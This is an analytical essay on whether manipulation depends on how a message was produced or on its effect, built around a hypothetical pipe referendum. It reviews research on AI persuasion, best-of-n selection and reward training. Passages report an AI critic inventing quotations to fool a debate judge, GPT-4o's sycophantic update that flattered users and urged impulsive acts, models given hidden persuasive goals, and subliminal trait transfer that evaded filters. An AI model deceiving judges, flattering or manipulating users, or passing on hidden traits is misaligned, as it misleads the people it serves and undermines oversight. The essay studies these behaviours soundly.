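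The contest worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time because long answers impressed the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to fool the judge unless someone restricts them.

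An opponent may not need to be optimized to counter an optimized message. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n sampling to study the two sides separately. On coding problems, choosing the solutions a judge liked best reduced accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Also choosing the critic's most effective criticisms made no measurable difference. The experiments covered only 28 main questions, so they could have missed a small effect.

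In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. The weakest judges did 6.3% better than with debate, while stronger ones did about 3% worse. Alexander recommends something similar for people, praising researchers with conflicting results on fact-checking who designed a joint study and published its findings.

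Economic theory also suggests that a rival speaker doesn't always help the audience. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) models speakers who can say anything without penalty. A second speaker can help by blocking persuasion that would have led the audience to a worse choice, but in the main outcomes the paper compares, a more biased second speaker never helps.

For the pipe vote, these results support letting voters hear from a capable opponent and giving them figures they can check. They offer less support for helping both campaigns optimize equally. But most of the experiments used questions with known answers and judges who read both sides. In the pipe vote, the answer depends partly on voters' priorities, and many voters will read only one leaflet.

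### The rival and the reader

In sport, the clearest victim of doping is the athlete who came second. Nautilus' *The Moral Argument for Doping in Sports* (2015) reports Savulescu's observation that fans can also feel personally wronged, as many did by the cyclist Lance Armstrong. Voters have more at stake than fans because they have to live with the result of the vote, and their complaint is different from the losing campaign's.

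If nobody campaigns against the new pipes, the campaign in history B has no rival to treat unfairly, but its leaflet is still manipulative on the "careless" version of Klenk's view. If an opponent tests its own leaflet just as thoroughly, the contest is fair, and on that view both leaflets are manipulative. A contest can also be unfair without manipulation, as when a rich campaign sends the engineer's leaflet to every household and its opponents can't afford postage.

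Unfairness between campaigns can still hurt voters, who may hear a strong case from one side and almost nothing from the other. That gives them a reason to want the weaker side to be better funded. But if the town paid for the "no" campaign's test readers, it would resolve that campaign's complaint about testing, while a voter who objects to how the "yes" campaign chose its words would still object.

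## Does manipulation lie in the sender's process or the receiver's mind?

Manipulation can lie in either, because people use the word to complain both about how a sender treats the people she wants to influence and about what her influence does to them. Usually both complaints apply, but only the first could apply to the pipe campaign in history B, because its leaflet did nothing to voters that the engineer's leaflet wouldn't have done.

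Philosophers don't always make clear which complaint they mean. Jongepier and Klenk point out in a note to their 2022 collection, *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, that most definitions come in two versions. For example, if manipulation is covert influence, it might require that the sender intend to hide something, or only that the target end up unaware of something important. Receiver-side accounts use the second version.

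### The case for the receiver

The simplest argument for locating manipulation in the receiver's mind is that it explains why people object to being manipulated. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that manipulating someone "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Someone whose decision has gone wrong in this way has an obvious complaint, even if she knows nothing about the sender.

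Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition also describes what happens to the target. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone "such that she falls short of ideals for belief, desire, or emotion", in ways that are typically or probably not in her self-interest. This resembles Noggle's account, in which manipulators try to move psychological levers away from their ideal settings. As Klenk reads her, Barnhill's main addition is the harm to self-interest. But her definition doesn't include the sender's intentions or beliefs, so it can avoid Noggle's awkward result that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't acting manipulatively.

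Barnhill's definition requires somebody to decide how much fear is appropriate. In a chapter of the 2022 collection, Barnhill discusses an ad that President Donald Trump's political team ran in 2018. It combined images of Central American migrants heading for the US border with clips of Luis Bracamontes, a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. On Noggle's account, the ad isn't manipulative if its makers thought the fear was justified. On Barnhill's definition, their sincerity wouldn't matter, but a critic would have to show that the fear was excessive, which is close to what the two parties were already arguing about.

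In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) tries to avoid arguments about what is rational or good by letting the target set the standard. He proposes that an AI statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move people away from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where someone has shown them all the relevant information available to humanity and they have had enough time to think. The conditions are only semi-ideal because people may still misread the information or reason badly. Researchers could, in principle, put real people in roughly this position and ask them what they endorse.

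Tarsney defines deception in the same way, but for beliefs. Suppose a voter is 40% confident that the town's water is dangerous, and would settle on 60% after studying everything. A leaflet that raises her confidence to 70% isn't deceptive, because she goes from 20 points away from her considered view to 10. A leaflet that raises it to 90% is deceptive, because she ends up 30 points away.

Tarsney ignores the sender's mind for two reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions, and a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He also rejects definitions that depend on bypassing someone's deliberation. People might take an AI's advice without deliberating because it is so trustworthy, and he sees nothing wrong with that if it leads them to choices they would endorse on informed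 reflection.

This focus on results leads to strange verdicts. Suppose the townspeople would vote for new pipes if they studied all the evidence. Then a language model that terrifies them into voting yes does not count as manipulating their vote, although it may have deceived them about how dangerous the water is. Suppose instead that, after studying the evidence, they would rather spend the money on a school. Then a calm and accurate AI-written leaflet for new pipes counts as manipulative if it tends to win votes.

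Tarsney estimates that properly evaluating one model with this test would also take thousands of hours of human work, because researchers would have to find out what many people believed before the message, after it, and after examining the evidence at length. He wants whoever publishes AI-generated content to disclose the model and prompt behind it, so that readers and automated checkers can see whether someone asked for something misleading. On his view, how a message was made can be evidence of its likely effects, but it is not part of what makes the message manipulative.

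### Judging the mechanism

El-Sayed and colleagues look at how a message works, not where people end up. On their definition, an AI output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behavior, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It does so in ways likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of her decision-making.

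A catchy headline might meet the first two conditions but not the third. None of the conditions requires an intention or a bad outcome. Rational persuasion can also have a bad outcome. For example, someone could give you excellent reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal when neither of you knows that the child is allergic to it.

El-Sayed and colleagues defend this approach partly on practical grounds. The same advice can affect people differently. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. A company can't easily predict which users it will harm, but it can check whether its model shames or frightens them. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to apply to real conversations, since a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and also make a client feel ashamed of his body.

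Akbulut and colleagues applied this approach in nine experimental studies in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The topic was a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds or a choice between two invented food supplements. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus.

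Every participant who chatted got a model with a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one condition, the model was instructed to use particular manipulative techniques, and in the other, it was instructed not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses in the first condition and 8.8% in the second.

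The extra cues made surprisingly little difference to the results:

- On public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two.
- On investments, the version with instructions to manipulate did better than the other on only one of four measures, which was how often people became surer of a view they already leaned toward.
- On supplements, it was better at getting people to switch sides, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

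People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. The appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, or the model may have used fear mainly when people were already resisting. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons.

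A mechanism account and an outcome account would therefore rank these two versions differently. On El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the version that used three times as many cues is probably more manipulative, even where it changed no more minds. But the cue count describes the text, so it doesn't show that the cues damaged anyone's reasoning. The study also doesn't test Tarsney's definition, because nobody asked participants what they would have chosen after examining the evidence thoroughly.

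### Four leaflets

A message can be selected for effect or for reasons, and it can work by exploiting a weakness or by engaging people's reasoning. Here is a leaflet from the pipe vote for each combination:

| | Exploits a weakness | Engages reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected for effect** | *Deadline*: The winning draft says tonight is the last chance to protect your children. Voting is open for another week. | *Test winner*: The winning draft is the accurate leaflet from history B. |
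| **Selected for reasons** | *Photograph*: An engineer adds a picture of a sick child because she thinks it shows how serious lead poisoning is. Readers panic and ignore her figures. | *Plain leaflet*: An engineer writes down what convinced her, as in history A. |

The engineer in Photograph doesn't mean to exploit anything, but her picture works through the same weakness that a cynical campaign might have targeted.

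The next table shows which leaflets are manipulative on each account. It assumes that the campaign knows its deadline is false and that voters would endorse new pipes after studying the evidence. For definitions that cover only AI outputs, it also assumes that an AI produced all four leaflets.

| Manipulation is... | Deadline | Test winner | Photograph | Plain leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| indifference to revealing reasons ("careless" version) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
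| trying to move people from what the sender thinks is ideal | Yes | No | No | No |
| making people fall short of ideals | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| using a mechanism that damages decisions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| leading people away from what they would endorse | No | No | No | No |

If voters would reject new pipes after studying the evidence, and each leaflet tends to win votes, every answer in the last row becomes yes. The other rows match on Deadline and the plain leaflet but differ on the other two.

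Test winner has a real counterpart in Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, which built a database of voters who might support him and the issues they cared about, then contacted them about his positions on those issues. Barnhill asks whether this would be manipulative if every message were true and informative. She considers the objection that voters got a skewed picture of his platform. But people give a candidate only limited attention, and hearing about the issues that matter most to them may be the best use of it. On the indifference view, the verdict would depend on whether the campaign would have sent uninformative messages if those had worked better, which the voters couldn't see.

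Photograph is a problem for accounts based only on the receiver. Graff makes a similar point by changing his story about Alice and the concert ad. In the new version, no ad interrupts the party photos, but her friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert. She may decide just as badly, but few people would say that Brandon manipulated her, since he had no idea what state she was in. Few would say that the patch of mud or the stranger who looks like Daniel's ex manipulated anyone, either.

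A critic of Test winner needs to show that a bad process is enough for manipulation, but cases like Brandon's show only that a bad effect isn't enough.

### Can the same words be innocent from one sender and manipulative from another?

Suppose two neighbors receive the same accurate leaflet, one from the engineer and one from the campaign. Both check the figures and vote yes for the same good reasons. A philosopher then tells the second neighbor that the campaign manipulated her, but that the engineer didn't manipulate the first. She could reasonably ask what happened to her that didn't also happen to the first neighbor. If nothing did, it is hard to see what she has to complain about.

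The objection works only if the words, the readers and their reactions are all the same. Under receiver-side accounts, too, identical words can deserve different verdicts, because people react to them differently. El-Sayed and colleagues say that burying someone in technical terms she can't understand is manipulation that only looks like rational persuasion. The same terms might be a good argument to another engineer. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

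Some wrongs depend only on the sender. If a plumber tells you your water is safe when he believes it isn't, he has lied to you, even if he is mistaken and the water is fine. An honest plumber could have said the same words with the same effect. But if someone gives you water he thinks contains arsenic, and it turns out to be clean, he has only tried to poison you. So the disagreement is about whether manipulation is more like lying or more like poisoning.

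Manipulation may lie partly in both. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that separate accounts of manipulating and of being manipulated could help. The campaign might then have acted manipulatively toward the second neighbor without her having been manipulated. This seems to describe the attempt correctly, but Gorin's reader of the secret journal would probably reject it, since she thinks the man succeeded in manipulating her.

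The usual reply to the objection is that an act can be wrong, or a policy dangerous, even when it harms nobody on a particular occasion. Graff compares harmful online influence to asbestos. Exposing people to asbestos wrongs them, whether or not any of them develops cancer. Suppose the campaign runs the same test in ten towns, and the winning draft is accurate in seven of them and resembles Deadline in the other three. The campaign treated all ten towns the same way, and seven received an accurate message only by luck.

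Tarsney reasons similarly when he argues for holding AI to stricter standards than people. Listeners have learned to discount a lawyer's claim that she is confident of winning, and no lawyer can talk to millions of clients at once. An AI could do much more damage with equally mild exaggerations. So although he defines manipulation by its effects, he would apply that definition to a leaflet from a language model but not to the same leaflet from an engineer.

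The reply is a convincing criticism of the campaign's method but a less convincing account of what the second neighbor suffered. Asbestos leaves people at risk for decades, while her risk ended when the campaign chose an accurate draft. In history D, a checker removed inaccurate drafts first, so there was much less risk to begin with.

### A right to one's own reasons

Graff judges such influence by whether it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk, whether or not anyone calls it manipulation. Autonomy here includes being able to make choices that fit one's own commitments and plans.

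Looking at people's plans reveals a fault that the other accounts could easily miss. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French, but every evening her feed offers something else that she has good reason to do. She never learns French, though she never decided to give it up. Someone who checked each message separately might find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the messages together. Graff says that one evening makes little difference to her autonomy, and the same is presumably true of one leaflet about pipes.

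One objection is that people often act for poor reasons anyway, so there may be little autonomy for an algorithm to undermine. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that an influence is objectionable if it is likely to leave people with substantially less autonomy than they would otherwise have. Whether social media does this is an empirical question, and he says his examples are mainly illustrations.

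On his proposal, the harm occurs in the receiver, and the sender does wrong by taking a risk she could have avoided. This makes the proposal easier to apply to companies, because a critic only has to show that the risk was predictable. It also means that Test winner is objectionable only if the campaign's method was likely to produce something worse.

### Impaired consent or exploitation?

Lawyers have had a similar argument about undue influence, a doctrine that lets a court cancel a gift or contract because one person had too much influence over another. Suppose an elderly man leaves every financial decision to his accountant, then gives her his house. She never asked for it and believes he has thought it through. If a court should cancel the gift, is that because something was wrong with his decision or because she did something wrong?

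In a 1995 essay, *On the Nature of Undue Influence*, the legal scholars Birks and Chin argued that the problem is the giver's "excessive dependence". On their view, a man who gave his house to an accountant he depended on too heavily can get it back without proving that the accountant wickedly exploited him. The Privy Council, a senior appeal court, later agreed that undue influence need not be a civil wrong, though it is unclear whether it accepted their whole theory. The title of an article by Bigwood names the two alternatives, "impaired consent" and "wicked exploitation". Other critics think the cases involve both.

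The appeal of each theory depends partly on what the court is asked to do. Returning the house corrects a defective decision, so it makes sense to look at the man who made that decision. Punishing the accountant would require some fault on her part. The readers of Photograph are in the old man's position, since they can say that panic distorted their votes without accusing the engineer of anything.

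The parallel helps a critic of Test winner much less. Its readers' consent wasn't impaired, and the campaign didn't exploit them in the ordinary sense. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argues that exploiting a person means using her by taking advantage of a vulnerability. The campaign used its voters, but it did so by giving them accurate information they could judge. So even the theory of undue influence that focuses on the defendant's conduct gives no reason to condemn it.

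### Requiring both faults

A hybrid account could require both a bad process and a bad mechanism. Pepp and her co-authors hold roughly this view, since they require that the influence bypass people's rational decision-making and that its tendency to influence them help explain why it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other hybrid accounts. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of nonrational means that make someone's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, even in some cases where the target does the right thing for the wrong reason. Under Renzo's definition, unlike Tarsney's, a campaign that terrifies people into a vote they would endorse could therefore be manipulative.

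On a hybrid account, only one of the four leaflets, Deadline, is manipulative. This fits most people's reactions to Brandon, and it means that the teacher who keeps her clearest example isn't manipulating anyone. The drawback is that, on this account, nobody has manipulated the readers of Photograph, even though they panic just as badly as the readers of Deadline. This seems acceptable, because they can still say that the leaflet frightened them out of thinking clearly and that the engineer should have been more careful.

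On hybrid views, a message's history still matters. Suppose the campaign had tested the engineer's leaflet with the photograph and sent it out because it made test readers panic. The campaign's readers would see the same words and picture as the engineer's readers and panic in the same way, but only the campaign would have manipulated anyone. This is much easier to accept than the same claim about the accurate leaflet, because both groups of readers clearly have something to complain about, and the history determines what they can accuse the sender of.

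A defender of the indifference view can object that a hybrid account makes manipulation a matter of luck. The campaign runs the same test with the same attitude whether the winning message is accurate or terrifying, yet on that account it manipulates people only in the second case. The objection is fair, but people judge many other acts this way. A drunk driver who gets home safely has been as reckless as one who hits a pedestrian and deserves blame for that, but he hasn't injured anyone.

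There may also be no definition that settles the mixed cases. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any combination of persuasion, deception and coercion can explain the concept. He thinks influences can be more or less like the clearest examples of manipulation, depending on features such as exploiting a vulnerability, hiding how they work or having effects the target doesn't want. Deadline has all three features. Test winner may hide how it works, since voters don't know about the other 15 drafts, but it has neither of the other features.

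## Which part of a language model's history counts?

Any selection that affected the wording counts, whether it happened among drafts of this message or earlier, in training. An investigator of history B could find the 15 drafts of the pipe leaflet that the campaign rejected. In history C, where a developer had rewarded the model for moving readers, she would find only a set of weights, but those weights can shape the wording just as choosing among drafts did in history B.

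### How a reward gets into the wording

Reward training works through many small changes in probability. Suppose a model opens half its leaflets with a striking number and half with the cost. The first kind shifts readers by six points on average and the second by four, so each round of training makes the striking number a little more common. The model uses the same weights to write leaflets about buses and pipes, so the tendency to open with a striking number can carry over to topics that never came up in training.

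Developers often limit this process by penalizing the model for drifting too far from its original way of writing. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the ideal result:

new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the two-point difference in reward multiplies the odds of the striking number by e², or about 7.4, and its share of openings rises from 50% to 88%. If β is 2, its share rises only to 73%. In this formula, training changes the odds only of texts the model could already have written.

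Best-of-n sampling favors the same opening without changing the weights. If leaflets that open with the striking number always score higher, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts will open with the cost only if all 16 do, which happens about once in 65,000 tries.

### How far can 16 drafts move the output?

Researchers usually measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text, they divide its probability with selection by its probability without selection and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the texts that the selection sends. It is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n sampling, it is at most

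ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For 16 drafts, this is about 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. (Nats use natural logarithms and bits use logarithms to base 2.)

The formula comes from ranking every text the model might write by its score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n drafts ranks below *u* only if all n drafts do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. The best draft's rank therefore has density n*u*ⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draft. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio of these densities over the best draft's possible ranks, weighted by their density, gives the formula.

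| Drafts | Largest possible KL divergence | How often the winner beats a fresh single draft, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats (0.28 bits) | 67% |
| 12 | 1.57 nats (2.26 bits) | 92% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats (2.65 bits) | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats (8.52 bits) | 99.9% |

Many earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it gives only an upper limit. In their counterexample, a model writes one of two texts with equal probability. Selection can make the better text almost certain, but the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many drafts there are. The formula is nearly exact when every possible text is very improbable, as a whole leaflet usually is.

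Best-of-16 sampling can make a text at most 16 times as likely as before. It makes most texts less likely, because only those that score better than about 83% of what the model writes become more likely.

None of this measures the effect on readers. The same would be true if a checker had scored the drafts for accuracy instead. If the 16 drafts are nearly identical, choosing the best one will hardly matter to anybody.

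### Moving the selection into the weights

A developer can also train a model to imitate its own best-of-n output. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) adjust a model until its single drafts are distributed roughly like the drafts that best-of-n would select. This saves computation because the model no longer has to write n drafts for each question.

According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one round of this training makes a model only as good as best-of-n sampling from the original, but developers can repeat the training. If the imitation were perfect, two rounds with 16 drafts each would be equivalent to best-of-256 sampling, and the limit on the divergence would rise to 4.55 nats. Developers can also keep using best-of-n sampling and train the model to supply better drafts for it. Such a model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones.

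Selecting among drafts can also have much the same effect as training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) presents a selection method that picks a draft partly at random, favoring those with higher scores. As the number of drafts grows, the method's output approaches the ideal result of reward training given above.

This is a problem for the view that history B taints the leaflet and history C doesn't. Suppose the campaign in history B decides that 16 drafts cost too much and trains a model to imitate the winners. If the imitation is exact, voters have the same chance of receiving any given leaflet as before. The campaign no longer rejects drafts, but it is hard to see how a change made to save money could make the leaflet more honest.

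Actual training is less clear-cut. The scores in history C were for other messages, so the model may have picked up habits that worked on those topics but have no effect in a message about pipes.

### Both kinds of selection, tested on people

A study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, tried both methods. Its three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, then rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared these participants' final opinions with those of a control group, most of whom had chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic such as dogs.

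The researchers put selection into the weights by training two open-source Llama models to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had shifted opinions more than expected. They selected among drafts by using their reward model to choose among 12 replies at each turn. They tested each method alone, both together and neither. By the formula above, choosing among 12 replies can move the output by up to 1.57 nats per turn, or about 11 nats over seven turns.

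The table compares these methods with other ways of changing a model:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reward model chooses among 12 replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | +2.29 | −5 to −28, depending on the model |
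| Ten times as much computing in pre-training | +1.83 | +5.02 |

The first two rows are for the Llama models, whose average effect without either method was 7.3 points. The last row is for open-source models with the same post-training. The instruction's persuasion figure is relative to simply telling the model to be persuasive, and its accuracy figures are relative to all the other instructions. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points.

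Training on persuasive conversations made the models more accurate but had no clear effect on how persuasive they were. One possible reason is that a change of opinion is a noisy measure of how persuasive the conversation was. The researchers adjusted for things like age and politics, but some of the "successful" conversations may still have been ordinary ones with people who were ready to change their minds. Training can have a larger effect, as the model prosecutors in the Old Bailey experiment showed.

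Commercial models gained less from the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily post-trained models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose between.

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed in their post-training. But OpenAI's methods are opaque, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had rewarded persuasiveness or produced it as a side effect.

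Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, as judged by another model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The combinations of model, training and instruction that the researchers predicted would persuade best moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They also made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation rather than 5.6, and about 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people, because one model made more inaccurate claims when the researchers told it to use fabricated information, but was no more persuasive.

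A leaflet would probably have less effect than these conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In a follow-up with GPT-4o a month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

The instruction given to a model can also be selected for persuasiveness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gave the winning instruction from the study just described, the one about facts and evidence, to the commercial models that beat champion debaters. The models' advantage seems to have come mostly from volume, since they averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held a model to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. So a reader who finds a chatbot very persuasive can't infer that anyone trained it to persuade, because it may just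 be supplying a lot of information quickly.

### When approval is the reward

Training can favor responses for their effect on people even if nobody plans to influence anyone. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

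OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This early assessment covers several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

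Suppose a user asked GPT-4o that weekend whether she should quit her job to sell candles, and it enthusiastically told her to go ahead. Nobody had compared that answer with 15 others, and nobody at OpenAI wanted her to quit. But if OpenAI's explanation is right, the answer was enthusiastic partly because earlier users had rewarded agreement. On an etiological account of function, the enthusiasm could therefore have the function of pleasing users, even though no person intended it.

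OpenAI also selected among whole models. Before the launch, some expert testers said the new version "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway, because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. This resembles history B, with versions of the model in place of drafts of a leaflet.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A model can also inherit a habit from text that shows no sign of it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a "student" copy of the same model on the lists. After training, the student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

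In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested this with ordinary sentences. They told the teacher models to love a certain animal and to paraphrase 1,000 sentences faithfully. Another model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's. The difference was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the researchers can't rule out that their filters missed small differences in meaning.

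In another version, the teacher scores existing training data instead of writing new data, and researchers keep the items that best agree with its bias (*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, 2026). *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used this method with a teacher biased toward owls and data that included posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Presumably nobody wrote those posts to promote owls, so any bias comes from which posts the researchers kept, much as a campaign can mislead voters by choosing among true facts.

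Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student model named wolves about 50% of the time when given the same system prompt as in training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt. Before training, it named them 9% of the time.

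Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports a very strong one, also using LoRA. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, the effect grew by a factor of 1.3 in Llama and 1.9 in another model, Gemma. Noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaning, for example on the saying that cats have nine lives, so the result suggests that the hidden signal lies mostly in quirks of the weights. Checking only for the teacher's own trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits.

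These experiments make it harder to say where a model's history stops. A developer might reward one model for persuading people and then train a second model on its output. The second model would never have been rewarded for persuasion, but it might inherit some of the first model's habit of persuading. That is speculation, since the experiments mostly used harmless preferences such as a love of owls. They also concern what models learn from text, so they are not evidence that voters absorb anything hidden in a leaflet.

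### Three views of inherited taint

There are three main ways to decide which parts of this history taint a message:

- On the inheritance view, if a model learned a disposition because of its effect on people, everything that comes from that disposition is tainted.
- On the single-message view, only selection of this particular message counts.
- On the difference view, what counts is whether this wording would have been different if the reward had been different.

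A good view should lead to sensible judgments about a plain factual question, advertisements in the training data, and a person who learned to speak well from applause.

| | Inheritance view | Single-message view | Difference view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasion-trained model gives the symbol for lead | Tainted | Clean | Clean |
| A model repeats sales talk it learned in pre-training | Tainted | Clean | Tainted where the ads changed the wording |
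| A speaker learned her style from applause | Tainted | Clean | Depends on what the audience applauded |

#### The symbol for lead

Suppose a model has been trained to persuade, and someone asks it for the chemical symbol for lead. It answers "Pb". Calling this answer tainted seems silly. A defender of the inheritance view could reply that the answer came from the model's knowledge of chemistry, not from its disposition to persuade. This reply is sensible, but it relies on the disposition having made no difference to the answer, so it gives up the inheritance view for the difference view.

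The single-message view is right about this case but has trouble with others. Under this view, the sycophantic advice about candles isn't manipulative, since nobody selected that answer. The campaign in history B could also make its leaflet count as non-manipulative by training a model to imitate the winning drafts.

It is more plausible as a rule about blame. A campaign might ask a chatbot for a leaflet without knowing that the developer had rewarded the model for persuasion. The campaign then hasn't chosen any words for their effect, though the training may have made persuasive wording more likely.

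The difference view needs to specify which other reward it uses for comparison. A model rewarded for getting chemistry wrong might have answered "Au", but that doesn't make "Pb" suspicious. The natural comparison is with a reward for showing people reasons or, for a factual question, for answering correctly and clearly. Under that reward, the model would still answer "Pb". If it had originally added "What a brilliant question!", it might now leave out the compliment, so part of an answer can be suspect even when the rest is not.

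#### Advertisements in the training data

Pre-training data includes advertisements, and copywriters often keep the phrases that sell. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that models trained on internet text seem to learn manipulative behavior by imitation, even when their designers don't intend it. On the inheritance view, almost every language model is then tainted, so the charge of manipulation no longer distinguishes between them.

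The phrase "only three left in stock" is common largely because it sells, so its success at selling helps explain why a model learns it. A defender could reply that pre-training rewards the model for predicting text, not for selling, but a user who sees the phrase is under the same pressure either way.

Under the single-message view, this pressure doesn't count unless somebody chose the phrase for this user. The difference view also has a problem, because pre-training includes no reward for persuasion to change. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests a solution. It argues that the whole training setup, including the data, matters when assessing a system's incentives. Applying the difference view could therefore mean asking what the model would have written if its training data had included no text selected for effect. A claim about low stock might disappear from the message,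 while the stated price of the mattress would stay the same.

#### The speaker who learned from applause

The last case is a woman who, over 20 years of giving talks, has kept the pauses and stories that won applause and dropped the rest. On the inheritance view, every talk she gives is manipulative, and so is any conversation in which the habit shows. The view would also make most good speakers manipulative, along with anyone who learned as a child that people respond well to a smile.

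Under the single-message view, she isn't manipulating her audience as long as she doesn't test tonight's talk on another audience first. This is kinder to her, but by the same standard, a demagogue who learned to frighten crowds by the same method and now does it without thinking isn't manipulating them either.

On the difference view, it matters why her audiences applauded. A reward for showing reasons would have taught her much the same style if they clapped when they understood something, but a different one if they clapped when she insulted their opponents. The same is true of a model rewarded for user approval, because users may approve of an answer for being clear or for agreeing with them.

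She can also notice that a story always gets applause, realize that it is misleading and stop telling it. If she instead keeps it because it explains her point well, the applause may no longer be the main reason she tells it. Other rewards can similarly limit the influence of approval on a model. OpenAI's primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy before the update, so we can't conclude that approval explains a particular answer just because some training rewarded it.

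#### What if the leaflet would have been the same anyway?

The difference view seems the best of the three, but the pipe leaflet raises a problem for it. Suppose the model in history C would have written exactly the same leaflet if the developer had instead rewarded it for explaining issues well. On the difference view, the leaflet is then not manipulative. A critic could object that the reward for moving readers still produced it, just as someone who pushes a man off a bridge has still pushed him even if he was about to jump.

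The objection is right about explanation, and someone judging the developer's conduct may want to insist on it. It helps the voter less, because a model that had learned to explain things well would have produced the same leaflet.

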